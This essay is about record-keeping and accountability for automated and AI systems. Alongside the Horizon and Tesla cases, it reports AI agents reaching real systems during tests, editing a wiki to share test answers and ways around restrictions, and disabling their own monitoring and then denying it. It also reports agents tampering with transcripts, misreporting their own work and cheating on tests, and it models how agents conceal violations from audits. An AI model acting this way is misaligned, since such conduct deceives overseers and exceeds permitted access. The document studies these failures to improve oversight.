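Subpostmasters suspected that someone was altering their accounts remotely. In 2015 the Post Office stated publicly that nobody could edit transactions once a branch had recorded them. While preparing for a parliamentary hearing that year, its chief executive had emailed colleagues to ask whether remote access was possible. "What is the true answer?" she wrote, adding that she hoped it was not possible. A colleague drafted a reply saying that neither the Post Office nor Fujitsu could edit transactions without the subpostmaster's knowledge.

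In *Bates & Ors v the Post Office Ltd* (2019), the High Court found that Fujitsu staff could insert, edit and delete transaction data without the subpostmaster's knowledge or consent, and that an inserted transaction could look like the subpostmaster's own. Fujitsu kept no logs of its most powerful users before 2009. From then until July 2015 it logged only when they signed on and off, and even the later logs were poor evidence of remote access. The experts could establish that staff had used one especially powerful role 2,175 times between 2009 and 2019, but very little about what they had used it for. Fujitsu kept separate paperwork for changes, but staff had filled in much of it afterwards, and the person who requested a change often monitored it too.

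The Post Office's auditors raised concerns about these controls in 2011. In 2013 the Post Office's risk committee considered another of the auditors' points, about how Fujitsu communicated its changes to Horizon. The committee decided that a fix costing over £1 million was out of proportion to the risk.

People made the remote changes, so they are only a partial guide to what happens when a machine acts. Horizon also acted automatically, and that could go wrong. In October 2012, a customer paid a £76.09 telephone bill at the branch in Lepton. After a failure, Horizon reversed the payment when the postmaster logged on again, and the Post Office charged the branch for the bill. The postmaster paid, but he denied making the reversal and brought in a forensic accountant because he feared for his reputation.

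*Draft Report on Horizon Data for Lepton SPSO 191320* (Rose, 2013), written by a Post Office fraud analyst, examines a reversal that the Post Office's own data clearly attributed to the postmaster. A Fujitsu engineer who had looked at the underlying data told Rose that the system had made the reversal, and that the standard extract, which the Post Office used in court, might not make the difference easy to see. Rose thought Horizon was working as it should, but she warned that people could misread such data in prosecutions and recommended marking every reversal the system made. The engineer thought an extra column for this would be relatively simple to add. Three weeks later, in *Email from Andrew Parsons to Rodric Williams*, Parsons (2013) advised the Post Office as its outside solicitor that an automatic reversal could be mistaken for a subpostmaster's and cause difficulties in court, though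 Fujitsu's raw data could settle the question.

An accurate record existed, but subpostmasters could not access it. They could look up their own transactions for 42 days, later 60, but only Fujitsu's audit data showed which keys someone had pressed in the branch. The Post Office had to request that data from Fujitsu, which had a scale of charges for it.

### The missing crash data in *Benavides v. Tesla*

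Fujitsu at least acknowledged having its data. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla in Key Largo, Florida, with the Autopilot driver-assistance system on, when he dropped his phone and looked down for it. The car ran a stop sign and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and badly injuring Dillon Angulo.

*The Washington Post* reported in August 2025 that, within minutes of the crash, the car had sent a package of video and sensor data to Tesla's servers and deleted its own copy. Tesla said for years that it did not have the package. Then a hacker working for the plaintiffs recovered traces of it from the car's computer, proving that the upload had happened, and Tesla found the file. Its lawyer told the jury that the company had been clumsy but had not hidden anything on purpose.

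The jury assigned a third of the responsibility to Tesla and two-thirds to McGee. Tesla's share of the damages came to about $243 million, of which $200 million was punitive. Some of the evidence favoured Tesla, since McGee had been pressing the accelerator and so overriding the car's control of its speed. For years the two families could not check either side's account of what the car had detected. They eventually could because they had lawyers who could hire a hacker.

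### Records that nobody had read

Anthropic had records of its models gaining access to real organisations' systems, but did not know this had happened until it searched them. On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic then searched transcripts of 141,006 of its past cybersecurity tests. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that in six of these runs, Claude models had gained access to the real systems of three organisations. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had left them connected. The earliest incident dated from April. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed anything, and Anthropic conceded that it and its testing partner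 could have reviewed their logs more thoroughly.

The search was incomplete because the AI agent Anthropic relied on to find the relevant transcripts missed some. In August, while gathering material for METR, an independent evaluator, the company came across the missed transcripts and found a fourth incident, from January. It then searched about 481 million transcripts, as it explained in September. An initial scan for signs of internet access picked out 9.2 million, and Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

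Reading the 9.2 million transcripts at one minute each would take a person about 75 working years, and the runs in the four incidents each lasted between 10 and 34 hours. Only software can read records on that scale. METR's investigation matters because the result is only as reliable as Claude's reading. Anthropic has since extended its after-the-fact monitoring to most of its other internal use of frontier agents, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts*.

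That same summer, two outsiders found a much larger episode on the open web. TNW's *No monitoring system caught the German wiki* describes how Sydney Von Arx, who heads the AI safety nonprofit Nightingale, and Cormac Slade Byrd were looking for signs of unauthorised agent activity when they came across DseWiki, a German site for programmers. The site had received about 20 edits in the previous decade before AI agents made more than 15,000, using its pages to share answers to tests they were taking and ways around their restrictions.

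A moderator had noticed the traffic in June and begun deleting pages. But the wiki kept a history of its edits, and Von Arx and Byrd, working with two colleagues, used it to rebuild the deleted pages. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) gives the resulting chronology. The agents first managed to write to the site on 24 May and went on to post under more than 3,700 names. On 21 June, visitors from OpenAI's network began browsing the site, and the editing stopped the next day.

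The edit history was reliable partly because neither the agents nor their developer maintained it. But it was poor evidence of who was responsible. About half the account names referred to OpenAI, and 98.5% of the edits came from Microsoft's cloud service, which OpenAI uses. As TNW points out, though, anyone can name an account after a company, and many other customers use the same cloud. The visits from OpenAI's network were better evidence, and OpenAI acknowledged the episode in September, after Reuters reported it.

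Someone at OpenAI apparently found the wiki in June, but the company has not explained how, so TNW's conclusion that no automated monitoring caught the agents goes a little beyond the evidence. The company did not make the episode public, explaining that it had historically treated such behaviour as a research matter. Nolan (2026) notes in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* that no US law required it to disclose. Fortune (2026) reported two days later that researchers had traced agents apparently built by OpenAI to several more websites.

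People probably discover incidents of this kind most often on public sites with good edit histories. Nobody outside Anthropic could have found its four incidents by searching the web, so the number of known cases is a poor guide to the actual number.

### When the agent's own report is the record

A person who delegates a long task to an AI agent usually reads a summary of what it did. *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) examines how such delegation goes wrong, using 163,487 posts about AI agents from eight Reddit communities. The researchers defined 23 kinds of failure and used a language model to search the posts for them. The model found 6,623 instances in 4,367 posts.

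In 679 instances, or 10.3%, the agent misreported its own actions. One user learned that an agent had not updated one of 15 files, although it had reported doing so. Only three kinds of failure were more common: running on without making progress, ignoring an instruction, and departing from the expected course of the work. Agents also misdescribed the state of the files and systems they were working on (213 instances), the tools they had (204) and the sources they cited (52). In total, 17.3% of the instances involved some kind of misrepresentation.

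These are shares of complaints, so they do not show how often an agent's report is false. People post about failures that annoy them, and they cannot post about false reports they never caught. The language model also flagged failures conservatively, missing roughly a third of those identified in human labels. Mittal and colleagues do not treat the counts as rates. When they showed 73 experienced users written examples of the failures, the kinds those users had met most often were unrelated to the kinds that came up most on Reddit.

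The same users rated how serious each failure was and how easy it would be to notice. They tended to rate the more serious failures as harder to notice (a rank correlation of −0.61), and misreported actions were among the failures rated both serious and hard to notice. The two ratings may partly overlap by definition, since a failure can seem serious because it is hidden. Users who had experienced a failure thought it easier to notice than users who had only imagined it. This is weak evidence that failures are easy to notice, because anyone who had experienced a failure without noticing it would have answered that they had not experienced it.

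Users often respond to misreporting by checking the agent's work themselves. One participant now reviews file changes before accepting them instead of relying on the agent's summary. This works if the software keeps a separate history of the files. It would not help if the agent wrongly reported sending an email, unless the user could look in the outbox.

Anthropic's incidents show how an agent's own account can mislead even people who have the full record. The transcripts contained the models' commands, the responses from other computers, and the models' written reasoning. In July, Anthropic relied heavily on the reasoning, in which the models kept describing the real internet as part of a simulation, and concluded that the models had mistaken real targets for part of the exercise. In September, it wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on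 what Claude said it believed.

Anthropic had meanwhile tested the explanation on Claude Mythos 5, the model in the most worrying incident. Researchers restarted the model partway through the transcript and changed the evidence it saw. Clearer evidence that its surroundings were real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but its actions hardly changed until the evidence was unambiguous. When questioned afterwards, it was more willing to admit possible harm if researchers told it that no outside observer would see the answer. Anthropic found no attempt to conceal evidence in any of the incidents and attributed the behaviour to biased reasoning. But an automated monitor that read the model's reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning also convinced the monitor that everything was simulated.

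OpenAI found that agents had weakened its internal safety monitoring and that one of them then falsely denied it, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

### The argument from traceable outcomes

These cases suggest a general reason why missing records damage judgement. People learn how far to trust a system from outcomes they can trace to it. Without a record, they cannot trace those outcomes, so they base their trust on impressions and blame whoever is visible.

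People respond to outcomes they can trace. In the programming experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants found hidden defects more often just after the agent had visibly failed. But traceable outcomes do not guarantee calibrated trust. The students in the 1999 flight experiment could check every prompt against their gauges but still underestimated the aid. Mittal and colleagues found that users who had experienced a failure considered it less serious than others did and were more willing to delegate again. Some had presumably learned how to deal with it. Others may have given up on agents altogether after the same experience, and the study would not have included them because it recruited frequent users.

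Trust has other sources too, such as reputation or the label "AI", which made players more cooperative in the game described earlier. The premise is therefore true only in a weaker form, that traceable outcomes are one source of trust among several. But only these outcomes can show a doctor how well the assistant does with her own patients.

It is also too strong to suppose that nobody can trace an outcome without a record from the system. The wiki's edit history did the job for agents whose developer had published nothing. Subpostmasters could count their cash and see that it did not match Horizon's figure. What they could not do was find the cause, and an ambiguous log was no help with that. Suppose either the system or the postmaster might have reversed a payment, and someone looks at the log to find out which. By the ordinary rules of probability,

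odds that it was the system, after reading the log = odds before × (chance of this entry if the system did it ÷ chance of this entry if the postmaster did it)

At Lepton, the Post Office's data showed the postmaster's name whether the postmaster or Horizon had made the reversal. The likelihood ratio was therefore 1, and reading the log did not change the odds that Horizon had made it. If Horizon had reliably marked its own reversals, as Rose recommended, the log would have shown who or what made this one.

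When the evidence cannot shift the odds, people's conclusions depend on what they assumed beforehand, so trust can come to depend on impressions. The Post Office assumed that Horizon was robust, and its expert witness in the High Court put figures on that assumption. Horizon had produced about 3 million monthly branch accounts, so he reasoned that a bug that had struck 16 times had about a two in a million chance of affecting a given subpostmaster's branch in a given month. He similarly calculated that Horizon would need about 50,000 such bugs before there was a one in ten chance that a bug had caused a particular shortfall of £1,000.

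The judge rejected this analysis, and it addresses the wrong question. Because the shortfall had already happened, the chance that a bug caused it depends on how common bugs are compared with other possible causes. If subpostmasters stole £1,000 as rarely as bugs caused a shortfall of that size, in two branch-months out of every million, a bug and a theft would be equally likely explanations, even though both were rare.

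Missing records were only part of what went wrong with Horizon, though. Some employees knew that it could show false losses, and other people trusted it partly because those who knew had not told them. A better log would have made the problem harder to conceal, but someone would still have had to disclose it.

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for the way people near an automated system take the blame when it fails. The subpostmasters are an extreme example. After the 737 MAX crashes, the pilots were the obvious people to blame, and some American politicians did blame them, but the flight recorders had preserved the software's commands and much of the attention soon shifted to Boeing. The two cases differ in that state investigators with legal powers examine air crashes, and nobody of that kind examined branch accounts. Sometimes the person nearest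 the system is also at fault. The jury in the Tesla case had the recovered data and still held the driver mostly responsible.

### Does accountability make people check?

An employer might hope that telling staff they will be blamed for a system's errors will make them check its work. *Accountability and Automation Bias* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 2000) tested this with students at a simulated flight task, some of whom were told they would be accountable for their performance. Students who were accountable for their overall performance, or for the accuracy of their decisions, showed less automation bias. The paper attributed omission errors to lapses of vigilance, and commission errors to a failure to take other information into account combined with a belief that the aid's judgement was better.

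In their 1998 cockpit study, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had also made some of the pilots accountable, but this had no significant effect on their performance. Pilots who felt accountable regardless of the experiment did check the automation more and made fewer errors, but they may have been more careful people. Airline pilots are already accountable for their flights, so the experiment may have added little, whereas students in a laboratory are not normally accountable to anyone.

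The students also had accurate gauges in plain view, so a student who worried about having to justify an answer could check them. Subpostmasters had a much stronger reason to find out what had gone wrong, since they paid for shortfalls with their own money and some went to prison, but the data they could have used was at Fujitsu.

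## What makes a record reliable and readable

Even with Fujitsu's data, a subpostmaster would have had to find particular facts in it. To judge an action later, people need to know what it was, who or what took it, when, on whose authority, with what information, and with what effect.

### What to write down

The table shows a good entry for the night-time dose change on the ward.

| Item | Entry | What the doctor could not judge without it |
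|---|---|---|
| Actor | Medication assistant, version 4.2 | Whether a colleague or a machine chose the dose |
| Authority | Standing order allowing cuts of up to a fifth | Whether the assistant was allowed to do it |
| Inputs seen | Blood test taken at 02:10, result high | Whether the cut made sense at the time |
| Action | Command to the pump: 25 ml an hour down to 20 | What the assistant tried to do |
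| Effect | Pump running at 20 ml an hour | Whether the command worked |
| Time | 03:00 | Whether the cut came before or after her own |

The entry should include the test result itself, not just a link to it. If the laboratory later corrects the result, the link will lead to the corrected figure, and a decision that was sensible at the time will look like a mistake. The entry should also record the action and its effect on separate lines, because a command can fail.

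Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, argue that an important record should also state its scope: whether the observation finished, what it was drawn from, and what it left out and why. They describe a company that checked 3,413 public web addresses and excluded 82 because it might have read only part of the page. For 74 of these, its tool had stopped at exactly its limit of about eight megabytes, so even a genuine record of the page could cover only the beginning.

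### Who should write it

When a system writes the record of its own actions, the fault that caused a bad action can also distort the record. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) tested AI agents under pressure to reach a measured goal, and 22% of their reports described rule-breaking code as compliant. Kimi K3 clearly explained the conflict with the rules in 84% of the episodes in which it cheated, while Gemini 3.6 Flash never did. Every model stopped cheating when one sentence stated the rule, so these rates reflect the set-up as much as the models. The researchers could tell honest reports from false ones because they had logged every action somewhere the agents couldn't reach.

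Agents sometimes interfere with records they can reach. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* cites the independent investigation of the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, which found that at least 20% of the agents showed interest in tampering with their transcripts. About 7% of the transcripts contained faked tool use.

Ghanem and Al-Bander grade evidence from 0 to 3 by who could have altered it unnoticed. An agent's own account gets 0. A log that the agent cannot alter but its provider can gets 1, and Fujitsu's logs would have scored no higher. Evidence gets 2 if entries carry digital signatures and an outside witness holds a summary of them, which exposes later changes by the provider as well. Evidence gets 3 if it is recorded inside protected hardware that can prove which program produced it. If the hardware is sound, the provider cannot invent entries.

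An outside recorder can also miss information. The pump can log the dose it delivered, but it has no access to the blood test or the standing order. A hospital could record both by making the assistant fetch data and send commands through a separate gateway that logs what passes in each direction. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes such a gateway for AI agents. It runs on a different machine from the agent, permits or blocks each use of a tool, and logs every decision.

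### How a hash chain works

That gateway protects its log with a hash chain, which makes later changes visible. A hash function is a calculation that turns any text into a number of fixed length, the text's fingerprint. The same text always gives the same fingerprint, and changing a single character gives a very different one. In a chain, the software computes each entry's fingerprint from the previous fingerprint and the new event together:

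new fingerprint = hash(previous fingerprint, entry number, event)

*aiAuthZ* uses a standard function, SHA-256, whose fingerprints are too long to work out by hand. A toy rule shows the principle by multiplying the previous fingerprint by 7, adding the new dose, and keeping the last two digits. If the chain starts from 10 and the evening doctor sets the dose at 25, the first fingerprint is 10 × 7 + 25 = 95. The assistant then cuts the dose to 20, which gives 95 × 7 + 20 = 685, so the next fingerprint is 85. When the day doctor cuts the dose to 16, the result is 85 × 7 + 16 = 611, and the fingerprint becomes 11.

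Later, someone changes the second entry from 20 to 25. In the log, it now looks as if the assistant left the dose unchanged and the day doctor cut it from 25 to 16 by herself.

| Entry | True dose | Original fingerprint | Dose after the change | Fingerprint it should now have |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Evening doctor | 25 | 95 | 25 | 95 |
| 2. Assistant | 20 | 85 | 25 | 90 |
| 3. Day doctor | 16 | 11 | 16 | 46 |

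An inspector recalculates the chain from the start. The second entry comes to 90, but the log contains 85, so something has changed. A more careful forger would replace 85 with 90. Then the third entry comes to 46, but the log contains 11. To hide the change, the forger has to rewrite every later fingerprint as well. After that the log is consistent again, and only someone who kept a copy of the original last fingerprint, 11, can tell that anything happened. (With the toy rule, a forger could also look for a false dose that happens to give 85, such as 120. SHA-256 is designed to make such a search hopeless.)

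The same copy protects the end of the log. If the forger deletes the third entry, the first two still fit together and don't show that a third ever existed. Operators therefore need to keep the latest fingerprint somewhere the forger cannot change it, and *aiAuthZ* suggests storage that allows additions but no edits. If they copy the fingerprint only once an hour, someone could still remove up to an hour of recent entries unnoticed.

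### What a chain cannot reveal

If the assistant never logs its cut, the chain goes straight from the evening doctor's 25 to the day doctor's 16. Its fingerprints, 95 and 81, pass every check and match any copy kept elsewhere. A false entry written at the time would also pass.

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) cites an experiment with 28 planted omissions and false entries. A hash chain over the log that the agent's own software kept about itself flagged none of them, while a log kept outside that software flagged all 28. The paper also gives a short proof that signatures and hash chains over the entries a company submits can never establish that its agent kept to the rules, because a log that omits a violation looks the same as one from a run without the violation. Proving a violation is easier, since it takes only one authenticated action that is missing from a complete list of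 what the agent was allowed to do.

*Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) presents a logging system for agents that work through long tasks. The system protects the events that reach the recorder, but the paper explicitly lists completeness as a non-goal.

People can find missing events by comparing the log with something the agent does not write. The pump on the ward delivered 125 ml at the original rate between ten at night and three in the morning, then 100 ml at the lower rate over the next five hours, for a total of 225 ml. A log that omits the rate cut implies a total of 250 ml. A nurse who measures the infusion bag will find 25 ml more left than the log implies, which is good evidence of an unlogged change. Few actions on a computer leave such a simple trace, but people can also check a log against sent messages, bank statements and the history of a shared file.

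### Audits and concealment

Someone still has to inspect the records, and agents may behave differently if they expect an inspection. Gans and Holden (2026), in *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?*, model this using the economics of law enforcement. In that field's standard result, a penalty deters a violation if its size multiplied by the chance of being caught exceeds the gain, so inspections can be rare if penalties are severe. Gans and Holden add an agent that can spend resources to hide what it did, for example by rewriting its command history.

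An invented example shows what follows. The penalty is 100 points, and an audit always finds an open violation. For 4 points, the agent can conceal the violation so well that an audit finds it only one time in five. If *g* is the gain and *p* the share of actions audited, the agent can expect

open violation: *g* − 100*p*

concealed violation: *g* − 4 − 20*p*

It obeys if both are below zero, and otherwise does whatever pays better.

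| Actions audited | Agent that gains 5 | Agent that gains 10 | Chance of catching the agent that gains 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | Violates openly | Violates openly | 3% |
| 10% | Obeys | Violates and conceals | 2% |
| 35% | Obeys | Obeys | – |

Raising the audit rate from 3% to 10% deters the agent with less to gain from violations, but makes the other agent hide its violations. The auditors then catch that agent less often than they did at 3%. A fall in detected violations could mean better behaviour or better concealment, and the auditors could not tell which from the number alone.

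A company that trains an AI agent can set the penalty as high as it likes, because the penalty is only a score. With a penalty of 1,000 points, auditing a little over 3% of actions would deter both agents in the example. Gans and Holden show that rare audits can deter every kind of agent if penalties can be raised without limit, the evidence survives attempts to conceal it, and the agent cannot find out beforehand which actions will be audited.

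The evidence condition matters most for the design of records. Suppose the agent can erase all evidence of a violation by giving up the 4 points. The agent that gains 10 then keeps 6, whatever the penalty and however frequent the audits. The company would have to make erasure harder, for instance by keeping the log out of the agent's reach, or make violations less attractive. It could do the second by giving the agent 7 points for stopping and reporting that the task cannot be done. The violation would then gain the agent only 3 points more than stopping, which is less than the 4 it would lose by erasing the evidence.

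The audits also need to be secret, because an agent that can predict them can violate only when no audit is coming. Suppose the agent can give up 2 points to learn whether an action will be audited. With 1% of actions audited, it gains about 10 × 0.99 − 2 = 7.9 points on average, and a larger penalty would not deter it because it never incurs the penalty. The company would have to audit more than 80% of actions to make this strategy unprofitable.

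Gans and Holden apply the model to the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI's models had never solved most of the tasks that the agents discussed on their message board, stopping earned no credit, and the worst penalty the agents expected was disqualification. An unauthorised attempt was therefore never worse than giving up. Many agents already had the answers but kept attacking other systems to defeat a check they expected on how they had obtained those answers. OpenAI's grader made no such check. Evidence of the main violation survived the agents' attempts to alter it. Gans and Holden conclude that the failures lay in the size of the penalty and in fixing the grader in advance, which gave the agents a reason to learn about it.

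The model fits the incident well, but Gans and Holden chose the incident after the fact. They also assume that an agent weighs penalties as its designers intended, though they warn that a nominal penalty need not change how an AI agent ranks its options, and that the agent may give up nothing by concealing its actions if it uses the company's own computers to do so. The case for putting the log out of the agent's reach is stronger than the case for any particular penalty, since it holds even if the agent ignores penalties.

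### What the law requires, and from when

The European Union's AI Act makes some of this a legal duty for high-risk systems, such as those that rank job applicants or form part of a medical device. Article 12 requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs under their control for a suitable period of at least six months, unless other law, such as data protection law, provides otherwise. Article 26 puts the same duty on deployers, the organisations that use the systems.

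None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the amending law entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the first group of systems would have had to comply.

| High-risk systems | Original date | Current date | Delay |
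|---|---|---|---|
| Uses listed in the Act, such as hiring and credit scoring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 | 16 months |
| AI in products with their own safety laws, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 | 12 months |

Systems already on the market by the relevant date are exempt from the duties unless their design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A medication assistant that counts as a high-risk medical device, sold to a private hospital in July 2028 and never redesigned, might never have to meet the requirement.

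The amending law does not change the wording of Articles 12, 19 and 26, but it may narrow where they apply. The Commission can limit the duties in Articles 12 and 19 for products whose own safety laws give equal protection, and it has until 2 August 2027 to specify where. Industrial machinery has moved out of the main high-risk regime. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3* requires the Commission to write the technical requirements, including Article 12, and some of the providers' duties, including Article 19, into the machinery rules instead. This requirement does not mention Article 26, which sets out the deployer's duty.

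The rules for automated driving are narrower and already apply. UN Regulation 157, in force since January 2021, covers cars approved to keep their lane without the driver's constant attention. Each car must record when the system switched on or off, asked the driver to take over, began an emergency manoeuvre or detected a collision. Manufacturers must protect these data against tampering and make them retrievable after a serious crash. The 2026 amendments to EU law do not affect this regulation.

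The driving rule lists the events to record, while Article 12 sets a minimum list only for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features. But the driving record is meant to show whether the driver or the car was in control, so a bereaved family could not learn from it what the car's cameras had detected. Articles 12, 19 and 26 also give the people affected by a decision no right to read the logs, so a future subpostmaster could still be unable to see a complete record that someone else holds.

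### Privacy and storage

A record of an agent's inputs will include patients' test results, customers' letters and much about the staff who work alongside the agent. Keeping this data for years creates a target for thieves and a means of surveillance, but deleting it seems to defeat the purpose of a log that nobody can change.

*aiAuthZ* reconciles the two by encrypting the contents and computing the chain from the decisions taken and fingerprints of the contents. When the retention period ends, it wipes the encrypted contents, keeps the entry, and adds a new entry noting the deletion. An inspector can still verify that the agent made a request at three in the morning and that the gateway allowed it. *Agent Flight Recorder* also encrypts contents by default and lets the owner disclose single events, so a hospital could show a family only the entries about their father.

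A fingerprint can reveal an entry's contents if they are short. Anyone who knows that an entry encodes a whole-number dose from 1 to 100 can compute all hundred fingerprints and see which one matches. Designers can prevent this by mixing a secret random number into each entry before computing the fingerprint, and destroying that number along with the contents.

Erasing a decision's inputs also prevents anyone from judging whether the decision was reasonable, however the system is designed. The retention period should therefore be at least as long as people are likely to take to complain. Six months would have been far too short for the subpostmasters, some of whose disputes ran for more than a decade. A hospital might keep a patient's entries for as long as it keeps the rest of the chart, which it already has to protect.

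Storage is a weaker objection. If the assistant logs 1,000 events a day at two kilobytes each, a year's log takes about 730 megabytes, which fits easily on a phone. Video and screenshots take far more space, so an organisation may reasonably delete most of them sooner and keep the text. Logging need not slow the agent much either. *Agent Flight Recorder* sets a target of less than a millisecond per event.

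### Can people find errors in a trace?

Many AI agents show their users a trace, which lists the steps they took, with explanations and often screenshots. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how well people find errors in traces from Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology firm.

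In the first study, people used the agent for several tasks at once and could step in at any time. Excluding attempts that timed out or had technical problems, they and the agent together got one of nine pizza orders wrong, five of ten recipe searches, and ten of twelve aquarium ticket comparisons. The person whose pizza order went wrong had believed the log, which listed three items in the basket, though the browser showed two. In six of the ticket comparisons, the agent could not find the child price and estimated it. Three people noticed, but none of them reached the right answer. Participants found the trace long and repetitive, and several had doubts that they did not pursue, including one who saw that the agent was not using the aquarium's official website and decided, "I'm just gonna trust it."

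The second study compared three shorter displays of finished tasks. Participants who used a flowchart of the agent's steps recognised 39% of wrong answers as wrong. The figure was 52% with a written summary that linked to screenshots, and 65% with a checklist of what a correct answer required, along with the assumptions the agent had made. The comparison is rough because each display came with its own questions, some of which may have been easier. But participants' explanations suggest why the flowchart did badly. People who accepted a wrong answer often wrote that the agent's process looked reasonable. A sensible plan can still go wrong in one step, and a summary of the plan does not show that step. The checklist took longest to use, and some people found it confusing without an account of what the agent had done.

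For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built the checklist into the full trace, so that clicking a requirement led to the relevant text and screenshot. Twelve new participants each judged four outputs with the ordinary trace and four with the new display. Half of the outputs were wrong. The counts in the table are calculated from the percentages and averages in the study.

| | Ordinary trace | New display |
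|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs recognised as wrong | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Correct outputs accepted | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| All judgements correct | 72.9% | 77.1% |
| Average time when recognising an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence when accepting a wrong output (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

People who found an error found it about 40 seconds faster with the new display. They did not find more errors, and the small gain in accuracy came entirely from two correct outputs that people had rejected when using the ordinary trace. When people were fooled, they were considerably more confident with the new display than with the ordinary trace. These results are tentative because there were so few participants. The statistical range for the time saved includes zero, and the range for the extra confidence only just excludes it. Participants could also use the web freely and often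 redid the task themselves, which may have hidden a difference between the displays.

The added confidence may have come from the green ticks beside completed requirements. The researchers prepared the ticks by hand from the agent's own reasoning, so the new display was a clearer version of the agent's self-report. If the agent wrongly stated that it had met a requirement, the display showed a tick. Ticks based on an independent record, such as the contents of the shopping basket, might better justify people's confidence, but the study did not test this.

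A trace also rarely shows what the agent failed to do. One participant could check individual facts but not whether the agent had searched everywhere it should have. The problem grows when several agents share a task. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that even if each agent's log is readable, the exchanges that led to a decision are scattered across many logs, and a person has to piece them together. The research institute Data & Society (2026) recommends that developers make it easier to connect an agent's final output to the work behind it, and that organisations using agents insist on access to incident records, independent review and clear procedures for reporting failures.

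### More records than anyone can read

Each participant in these studies had only a handful of traces to read, while a company running thousands of agents has millions. That volume makes it much harder to find problems nobody has complained about. It matters little in a dispute over one action, because an investigator can go straight to the relevant entries, as a Fujitsu engineer did at Lepton.

Software can do the first reading of a record. *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* (2026) tested a lightweight filter that passes only suspicious traces to a language model for full review. In two simulated systems, each with ten attacks and ten harmless runs, the filter cut the computing needed by 82% and 86%, and the audit still caught every attack and raised no false alarms. These results are promising, but 40 runs are far too few to reveal a low error rate.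 In the wider tests, the reviewing model also refused to assess 14 of the unsafe runs, apparently because its safety training led it to avoid the harmful material in the traces.

Too many false alarms can make such a filter useless. Jin, Sokol and Wagman (2026), in *Adaptive Enforcement with AI-Augmented Monitoring*, argue that when people must review whatever an AI system flags, more monitoring can produce a backlog instead of deterrence. Suppose agents take 100,000 actions a day, of which ten are harmful, and a filter catches nine of the ten but wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It raises about 1,009 flags. Staff who can review 100 of them, chosen at random, will find about one harmful action a day. Catching all ten harmful actions would barely improve this if the filter raised as many false alarms. If it still caught nine but wrongly flagged only 0.1% of the rest, it would raise about 109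 flags, and the same staff would find about eight harmful actions.

Adding more AI reviewers helps less than it seems, because similar models tend to miss the same things. Ghanem and Al-Bander use a formula from survey statistics. If the misses of *n* reviewers have a correlation of *ρ*, together they are worth

*n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

independent reviewers. At a correlation of 0.5, even a thousand reviewers are worth no more than two. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a panel of nine AI judges from seven model families that carried about two independent votes, which implies a correlation of about 0.44. Those judges were scoring text and not auditing agents, so the figure may differ for audits. It is still a reason for caution when a company uses its own model to search that model's transcripts, as Anthropic did.

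For the most important checks, Ghanem and Al-Bander recommend adding fixed rules that don't use a learned model. A hospital could have a simple program compare every dose the pump delivers with the limits in the standing order. The program would have none of the assistant's weaknesses with language, but it would miss a dose that was within the limits but wrong for the patient.

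## Alerts and approval requests that people stop reading

An alert warns a person of a possible problem, and an approval request asks her to allow or refuse an action before it happens. Both protect people only if she reads them. Staff can review a log at a quiet time, but alerts and approval requests interrupt other work, such as prescribing a drug or finishing a program.

Repetition makes people read less for two reasons. One is habituation, the weakening of attention to a stimulus that keeps recurring. A doctor can habituate even to an alert that is right every time. The other is learning from experience. If most alerts turn out to be false, she expects the next one to be false too and gives it less time. Habituation is automatic, whereas discounting an unreliable alert can be good judgement. The two effects should also respond differently to changes on the ward.

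| Change | A doctor who has habituated | A doctor who has learned that most alerts are false |
|---|---|---|
| The alert gets a new look | Notices it again | Still expects it to be false |
| She has a day without alerts | Recovers some attention | Has the same low opinion of the alerts |
| Every alert from now on is true | Still pays less and less attention | Gradually takes alerts more seriously |

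Habituation and learning usually occur together, because a system that raises many false alarms also shows many repeated alerts. A busy doctor may also have no time to read alerts, whatever she thinks of them. Few studies can separate these causes.

### Warnings that change their appearance

*Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) explains habituation as a comparison the brain makes automatically. People form a mental model of a warning the first time they see it. When a similar warning appears, they rely on the model instead of examining the warning. The model fades when they see no warnings for a while, so their attention should partly recover after a rest. A warning that looks different should also get more attention, because it does not match the model.

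In one experiment, participants saw computer security warnings over a five-day working week while a scanner measured their brain activity and an eye tracker followed their gaze. Some warnings always looked the same, while others changed each time they appeared, for example by gaining a red background or jiggling. Attention to the warnings fell over the week, despite partly recovering between days. It fell much less for the warnings that changed.

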